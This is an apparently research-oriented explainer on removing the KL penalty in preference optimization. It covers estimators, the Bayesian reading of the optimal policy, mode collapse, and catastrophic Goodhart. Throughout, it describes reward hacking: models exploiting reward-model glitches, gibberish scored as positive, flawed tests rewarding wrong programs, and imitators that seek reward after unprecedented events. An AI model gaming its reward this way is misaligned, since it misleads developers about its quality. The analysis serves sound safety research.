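# When It Is Safe to Remove the KL Penalty in Preference Optimization

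## What does the KL penalty do, and what does removing it mean?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text. It shifts the model towards responses that people prefer, or that a model of people's preferences scores highly. Most methods also apply a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version it started as. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift and gives the penalty its name. Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* still describes a KL term as the most popular restraint in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as of 2026. Since 2025, however, many developers have dropped it, especially when training models to reason or use tools.

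### From demonstrations to a reward

Most later work copied the pipeline in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, written π_ref. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

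Next the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs, one response preferred and one rejected. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

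P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The difference between two scores is then the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities the same, so a score has no meaning by itself.

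A reward model of this kind predicts human preferences only roughly. When Ouyang and colleagues held one group of labelers out of the training data, their reward models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most of the comparison data also came from the supervised models, so the reward model was trained on little text of any other kind.

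In the last step, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. Training maximizes the score, called the proxy reward, but the developers want a high true reward, which is the actual quality of the response. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

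*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists two proxies used in current pipelines besides reward models: a program that verifies the response and a language model that grades it against a rubric. A verifiable reward comes from checking the outcome, such as whether an answer matches or a test passes. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert judges verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Evidence from one setting is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

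### The objective, and what a nat is

With the penalty in place, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over responses that π itself produces. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. For a given prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. Swapping the two models changes the value, so it is not a true distance, though people in the field call it the KL distance.

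Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Now let the proxy reward be 1 for A and 0 for B, with β = 1. After subtracting the KL penalty, the trained policy scores 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532. A policy that always answers A scores 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, which is less than the reference policy's 0.5. The score is highest when the policy answers A with a probability of about 0.73. With β = 0, it is highest when the policy always answers A.

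The penalty rises steeply for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If the reference produces B once in a thousand tries and the trained policy produces it half the time, the divergence is 2.76 nats. If the reference never produces B but the trained policy sometimes does, the divergence is infinite.

For full-length text, it also helps to picture a new policy that keeps only a favored set of the reference policy's responses. If that set made up one in 400 of the reference policy's responses, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 6 nats, rising to 10 nats if the set made up one in 22,000.

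### Where the penalty came from

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. In earlier methods, the prior was the agent's own policy from the previous iteration or a uniform distribution. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a frozen copy of a pretrained network as the prior when fine-tuning generators of melodies and drug-like molecules. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, where they trained chatbots on a fixed batch of recorded conversations. They pointed out that one part of the penalty favors words to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, while the other favors entropy, meaning a policy that keeps its choices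 spread out.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the KL penalty when fine-tuning GPT-2. They wrote that it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty for coherence.

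They also tried training without the KL penalty. With a sentiment classifier as the reward, the model repeated the same few words whatever the story was about, and the classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. An entropy bonus alone did not fix the problem, because it spreads out the model's choices without keeping them close to natural language.

An accident in the same project showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's language natural without correcting a wrong goal. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training rewarded negative sentiment while still keeping the model close to ordinary language. The finished model wrote sexually explicit text in response to any prompt, because labelers had instructions to give such text very low ratings.

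Choosing β turned out to be awkward. Runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different KL distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target distance and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2; new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

If the target KL is 6 nats and the policy's KL is 9, the error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 steps. The team set targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, with continuations only 24 tokens long. According to Lambert, developers have since returned to a small constant β or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, dropped the penalty.

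### Estimating the penalty from samples

Real language models have far more than two responses. The sum in the definition runs over every possible string, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain why nobody should expect to compute it exactly for neural models. Training code samples instead. It draws a response from the current policy, looks up the log-probability that each of the two models assigns to each token, and adds up the differences:

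k1 = Σ_t [ ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Averaged over many responses, k1 equals the KL divergence, but a single sample can be far off. In the example above, drawing A gives +0.588 and drawing B gives −1.609, although the true value is 0.368 and KL divergence is never negative. John Schulman proposed a popular alternative, k3, in 2020. It adds the term π_ref/π − 1 at each token, which averages to zero and so leaves the mean unchanged, but keeps the estimate from going below zero. A now gives 0.143 and B gives 2.391. k3 is slightly noisier than k1 here, with a standard deviation of 0.67 against 0.66, and Amini and colleagues found cases in which the variance of k3 is unbounded. Their estimator computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, and its variance is never higher than that of k1.

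Developers must also decide where to apply the KL estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual RLHF setup, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the response and the penalty is applied at every token. PPO follows this setup, subtracting k1 from the reward at each token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm that judges each response against others to the same prompt, adds k3 directly to the loss instead.

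The choice of KL estimator, and whether it goes in the reward or the loss, can determine whether the penalty restrains the policy at all. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that k1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference. With k3 in the loss, the pull exists but levels off as the policy makes a response more likely than the reference does. When the policy makes a response 100 times likelier, the correct gradient has a weight of 4.6, but k3 gives it a weight of only 0.99. In the mathematics training runs of *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably, k1 in the loss was unstable, and k3 in the reward collapsed. A positive β in a configuration file therefore doesn't prove that a run had a working penalty, and in a comparison "with and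 without KL", the run with KL may have had a broken one.

### Four things that "removing KL" can mean

Setting β = 0 removes the KL penalty from the objective. Training still starts from the same weights, but the reference policy no longer affects any update. Developers can still sensibly measure the policy's KL distance from the reference. Lambert shows such a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, using GRPO and a verifiable reward. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed, while the logged KL rose and then fluctuated.

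Direct alignment methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), includes a reference policy in its loss. Some others, such as SimPO and ORPO, use a loss without a reference model. SimPO compares only the probabilities that the trained policy assigns to the preferred and rejected responses, as *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes.

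A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. The penalty still discourages the policy from moving far between resets, but the total distance from the original model can keep growing. If every stage runs to convergence, resetting has the same optimum as lowering β in steps against a fixed reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two in practice, and lowering β did better than keeping it constant but worse than resetting the reference.

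Finally, a developer can keep only a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy from the recent policy that produced the samples. PPO and GRPO do this by clipping, which means that once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, changing it further in that direction does not improve the objective. Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, and the GRPO objective contains both, but clipping restrains each step without limiting the total change over many steps. A token that gains 20% in probability per round is more than ten times as likely after thirteen rounds. PPO and GRPO normally clip, so most runs with β = 0 ("no KL") still have a trust region.

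### What counts as safe

In this report, removing the penalty counts as safe if, at the checkpoint the developers would deploy, true quality is no worse than a run with a tuned penalty would have reached and the model has lost nothing that the developers failed to measure.

The standard applies to one checkpoint because quality can peak and then decline, and a team that stops at the peak never ships the worse checkpoints that follow. It requires comparison with a tuned penalty because almost anything looks good beside a β that is far too large or a penalty that does not work. Nobody can completely verify the condition about unmeasured losses, so in practice it requires testing for damage that the proxy reward cannot measure.

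Overoptimization is the most familiar kind of damage, and the gibberish that scored 99.97% is an extreme case. Another kind of damage is forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before. The penalty doesn't fully prevent forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues used one and still saw scores fall on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They largely reversed the losses by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

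Removing the KL penalty can also eliminate diversity in the model's responses. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that without a KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, no matter how many people would have preferred another. An actual run may stop well short of that optimum, but stopping short earns no extra reward.

The remaining risk is unstable training, in which performance swings or collapses before the run produces a usable model. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that a KL term can stabilize asynchronous training, where the samples come from an outdated copy of the policy. Developers tend to notice a collapse because the reward usually falls with it, but overoptimization, forgetting and lost diversity can all happen while the reward looks excellent.

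## Is the reference model a prior?

For any β above zero, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has an exact formula. It has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model in the prior's position. Some researchers consider this the real justification for the penalty. On this view, setting β = 0 means choosing to train without a prior.

### The policy that training aims for

Consider a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

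J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since r(y) equals β·ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

J(π) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence if the values in square brackets added up to 1. They don't, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Now π* is a probability distribution, and the objective becomes

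J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only at π*. So π* is the only maximizer, and maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence from π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gets the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. In that derivation, r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is equal for all responses at the optimum, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing.

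In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the formula gives Z = 1.859 and a best possible score of ln Z = 0.620. The policy that answered A 90% of the time scored 0.088 lower, which is its KL divergence from π*.

### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Training is then variational inference, which adjusts a model to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

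Their example is a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. One can also sample from π* without training, by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp(r).

The idea comes from the control-as-inference framework. Levine (2018) reviews this framework in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* and explains that control is exactly equivalent to inference when actions have deterministic results. Text generation meets this condition because choosing a token only appends it to the text.

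Without the penalty there is no posterior, and the target is whichever response scores highest. Korbak and colleagues note that this holds even with perfect exploration and a reward that fully captures human preferences, because a policy loses reward every time it gives its second-best response. They concede that one might want only the best output for a translation or a summary, but they reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

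They also argue that the method works because of the divergence, not the reward maximization. Maximizing reward without the divergence leads to degenerate text, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimize a divergence from a target distribution do well. On this view, training can fail either because the target is wrong or because the trained model approximates it badly.

### An example with three responses

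Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is useless but harmless, B is good, and C is a bad response that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The formula gives the optimal policy for each β:

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL distance (nats) |
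|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.86 | 2.21 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4.61 |

A light update helps. The true reward peaks at about 0.32, near β = 1.9, but below β ≈ 1.13 the model is worse than it was before the update. The proxy reward in the table keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who chose β by the proxy reward would choose zero.

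At β = 2, the formula multiplies C's weight by 4.5 and B's by 1.6. At β = 0.5, the factors are 403 and 7.4, and a factor of 403 outweighs a prior of 1%. The Bayesian arithmetic is correct in every row, but the evidence about C is false.

### How far the reading holds

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from a model of how the evidence arose. Here we stipulate that exp(r/β) is a likelihood. Fan calls it a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalized Bayes update. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) call the same step in control as inference "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" that people accept for its mathematical convenience.

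Their main objection is that exponentiated rewards leave out the agent's uncertainty about the rewards. They illustrate it with a chain of L states that ends in a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each step reduces the reward only slightly, so walking to the end once to learn the final reward is worthwhile. An agent that acts on exponentiated rewards continues or quits with equal probability at every state, so it needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end, while the Bayes-optimal agent needs one. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) makes the same criticism and also finds poor performance on simple tasks.

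Both papers are about exploration in unknown environments. That isn't the main difficulty in preference optimization, but the omission still matters there. A reward model outputs one number, whether it was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. In the three-response example, the reference model produces C once in a hundred tries, so labelers would rarely have seen it. A Bayesian who knew this would discount C's score, but exp(r/β) uses the full 3.

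Reading the reference model as a prior is exact in some cases. If the reward is β times the log of the ratio between a desired distribution and the reference, π* is the desired distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs such a reward for a mixture of two Gaussians. For language models, nobody has the desired distribution in the form needed to construct such a reward.

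β is also hard to justify in Bayesian terms. If the reward really were a log-likelihood, β would have to be 1. Setting it to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had returned the same verdict, and setting it to 0.1 counts one verdict ten times. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula do give β = 1 a natural meaning, because their score differences are log odds. At β = 1, π* multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. At β = 0.1, a preference of 55 to 45 becomes a factor of more than seven.

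In practice, developers tune β, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on such choices. The right value also depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates the β at which the optimal policy would pass a yes-or-no check 90% of the time. This β is 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, β is infinite, which means no training.

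Finally, a prior helps only where it is good, and a reference model's probabilities measure how often it writes a response, not how likely that response is to be right. In the three-response example, if the reference gave C a probability of only 0.0001 and the probability taken from C went to B, the expected true reward at β = 0.5 would be 0.72 instead of −0.86. If the reference instead gave C a probability of 0.10 and B 0.20, the trained model would be worse than the reference at every finite β.

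An overconfident reference can also destabilize training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment with a reference policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The researchers held that average action fixed and shrank the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stagnated or collapsed.

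The Bayesian formula also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that penalizing KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref) gives the optimum β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This isn't a posterior of the same kind. They note that GRPO may in effect be using this reversed penalty because of how it estimates the KL term. In the three-response example with β = 1, C has a probability of 0.12 under the usual penalty and 0.62 under the reversed one.

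### Ties among correct answers

When a verifiable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, many different responses can share the top score, so maximizing reward no longer singles out one response. Dymetman shows that every policy that gives only correct answers scores exactly 1, whether it always gives the same one or uses all of them.

One of Dymetman's examples has five responses, the first three of them correct. The base model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Discarding the wrong responses and rescaling gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which he calls the filtered model. Of all the policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the base model, at a KL distance of 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first response is 2.30 nats away. These two policies score the same when β = 0, but the filtered model scores higher for any positive β,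 however small, and π* converges to it as β shrinks towards zero.

The formula also shows how much such a penalty reduces accuracy. At β = 0.1, if the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 99.96% of the time. If the base model solves it once in 10,000 tries, the optimal policy solves it only 69% of the time. At the optimum, the penalty barely reduces accuracy on problems the base model can already sometimes solve, but it can reduce accuracy substantially on very hard ones.

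All this assumes that the model can represent π* and that training finds it. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily memorize one correct answer, but to match the filtered model, it must coordinate its probabilities at every branching point in the text. He tested this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match. The model's third token depended only on its second, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them.

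Dymetman attributes the collapse to small β combined with a restricted model. This explains the narrowing to three sequences better than the narrowing to one. Under his formula, a policy that spreads its probability over all three repeated sequences is just as correct as one that uses a single sequence, and it is closer to the base model. It therefore scores higher at every positive β. The model could represent such a policy, so gradient ascent must have failed to find it. He also found that a less restricted model, which could represent the filtered model, still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

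When several policies tie under the objective, the training algorithm can also determine which one training reaches. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a yes-or-no reward and no penalty converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting model. The analysis treats training as alternating complete projections onto the set of correct policies and the set of policies the model can represent. Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller, and Dymetman's less restricted model suggests they can lead to a different policy.

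### When the target itself lacks diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when β is positive and the reference gives every response some probability, the optimal policy also gives every response some probability. It concludes that the policy cannot collapse, but the result guarantees some diversity only in theory, because a response's probability can be so small that no one would ever see it.

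GX-Chen and colleagues make this precise by comparing two responses under π*. The constant Z cancels, leaving

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the higher-reward response becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Even perfect training would therefore produce a model that almost always gives the same answer. If the reward is learned, the 0.1 gap may be only noise in the reward model.

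If two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities at any positive β. For example, if the reference model writes one correct solution a hundred times less often than another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too.

When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, β determines which response is more likely. In one of the researchers' simulations, a familiar response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the familiar response was more likely at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

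They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favored. Their theory predicts less collapse than this, because with equal rewards the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base model almost never wrote "2", the training process itself must have removed much of the diversity.

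Their remedy keeps the penalty and changes the reward. Among responses that score above a threshold, it takes the one with the highest probability under the reference model and raises the rewards of the others until all of them have the same probability under π*. With this change, many runs on the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. The adjustment uses the reference model's probabilities, so a team that has discarded that model can't apply it.

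*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that the policy learns to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. The penalty is then not needed to prevent collapse, though developers can still use it to keep the policy close to the reference model.

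## What does a KL limit guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Developers rely on the KL penalty because they expect a policy near the reference to stay where the reward model is accurate. Whether this works depends on how large the reward model's errors can get and which responses have them.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It analyzes what happens to V when training raises U but the KL distance stays small.

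Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million tries. Ordinary responses score around 0, but because of a glitch the reward model gives this one 10,000. A new policy gives it once in a thousand tries and otherwise behaves like the reference. The mean proxy reward rises by 9.99, and the KL distance is

0.001·ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999·ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats

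Users would notice no change in 999 out of 1,000 conversations. The model is no better than before, although its proxy reward has risen sharply. KL stays small because it takes the logarithm of the thousandfold increase in the response's probability, then weights it by how often the new policy gives that response.

### How a heavy tail defeats the limit

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen at any scale if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones. They show in Theorem 1 that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, another distribution of scores can have both an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

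The proof generalizes the example. Suppose the reference policy scores above a threshold t with probability F(t). A new policy raises that probability to c/t, for a fixed c, by multiplying the probability of every response scoring above t by the same factor and scaling down the rest to compensate. Each boosted response scores more than t, so the mean score rises by about c or more. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

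The table gives the KL cost of raising the mean by about 10 in this way for two kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | Power-law tail, F(t) = t⁻³ | Exponential tail, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.020 nats | 9.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Theorem 3 extends the result from scores to language models. If a policy changes each response's probability under the original policy by a factor that depends only on the response's score, the KL divergence between the two policies equals the KL divergence between their score distributions. A language model can in principle produce any distribution over strings one token at a time, so a policy with the required distribution exists.

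If the true reward has a light tail, its mean cannot rise much while the KL distance is tiny, so almost all of the gain in U is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy in the theorem is no better than the reference, but it need not be worse, despite the word "catastrophic". It could be much worse if harms also have a heavy tail, because the same construction can make rare, extreme harms slightly more common.

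A fixed β restrains the policy differently from a fixed KL limit. In the one-in-a-million example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the glitch response almost every time, because the factor of exp(10,000) far outweighs the small prior. To keep that response below half of all output, β must be about 724 or more. At that β, a genuine one-point advantage changes the odds between two responses by only 0.14%, so the model learns almost nothing from ordinary rewards. A hard limit of 6 nats, one of the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, would still let the policy give the glitch response 48% of the time.

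The theorems show that bad policies exist within the limit, but they don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL distance are more likely to both keep growing, which would allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses, so it may give up quality to stay within the limit.

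Training also can't reinforce an exploit until it samples one, and a run of a million responses would include the glitch response about once. GRPO further dampens extreme rewards by dividing by each group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, no response can get a normalized score above 3.9, however high its raw reward.

### When a weaker penalty does no harm

By Theorem 4, the optimal policy's mean true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and X are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper bound.

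The exponential form of the optimum, which Korbak and colleagues read as a Bayesian update, explains why. The factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), where V is the true reward and X is the reward model's error. Since V and X are independent under the reference policy, each factor reweights only its own variable. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as if the reward model had made no errors, and lowering β shifts that distribution upward. This holds at every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. With an exponential tail, no optimum exists once β is small enough.

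For example, let V be normal with a standard deviation of 1 and X normal with a standard deviation of 2. At β = 1, the proxy reward rises by 5 and the true reward by 1, at a KL distance of 2.5 nats. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 10 and the true reward by 2, at a distance of 10 nats. Four-fifths of the proxy gain is error in both cases, but the true reward keeps rising as β falls. A developer in this situation could weaken the penalty without causing overoptimization.

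Independence is a strong assumption because it requires good and bad responses to have the same distribution of errors. The earlier three-response example violates it, because the only response with an error was also the worst one. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and show that an obvious weaker assumption is not enough.

In the paper's counterexample, the true reward V is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy reward is therefore right on average at every value of V. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores does not keep increasing V. The paper gives the limit of V as 0. It should be 1, the top of the noisy range, but either way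 the true reward stops rising while the proxy reward keeps rising.

The tails also matter for methods that don't use KL. Kwa and colleagues analyze a policy that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stricter conditions, including that V and the error are independent, raising the threshold eventually yields no improvement in V if the error has a heavy tail, and unlimited improvement if the tail is light. When one of two independent quantities has a much heavier tail, an extreme sum is almost always due mostly to that one.

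### The tails of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on text from Llama both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers give more weight to the Llama result because nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy.

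Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by 0.026 points. A policy that gave only the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own responses would raise the score far more at the same KL divergence.

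This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for these two models. Other models could still have the problem, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light tail in the total score also does not strictly prove that the error has a light tail.

This finding seems to conflict with experiments on learned rewards, in which true reward falls as the policy drifts. If the tails in those experiments are light, Theorem 4 implies that the errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, though they also mention that the reward models may have had heavier tails.

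A developer can eliminate heavy tails by bounding the reward. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 is already bounded, so no single response can dominate the average. But a bounded reward can still be wrong. If a flawed test awards 1 to a wrong program, a policy can learn to write that program every time. Bounding can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its rewards were clipped.

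### Staying close to an imitation

The reference policy, which we have so far treated as a trusted starting point, is in practice a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to this model does not ensure that the policy behaves like the people the model imitates.

One reason is that KL divergences do not add up the way distances do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the imitator is 0.01 nats, which is excellent by the standard used to train imitators. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes takes the action that people never take.

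Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a twin that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and reward-seeking behavior afterwards. No amount of data from before the event can favor one over the other. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to program, the twins keep at least 2^(−Δ) times the originals' weight.

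A policy that behaves like the twins therefore has a KL distance of at most about 0.69·Δ nats from the imitator, no matter how long it seeks reward. For a 100-bit switch, the limit is 69 nats in total, which is a lot for one chat response but very little for an agent that takes millions of actions. More training data barely helps, because although it makes simple unprecedented events rarer, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

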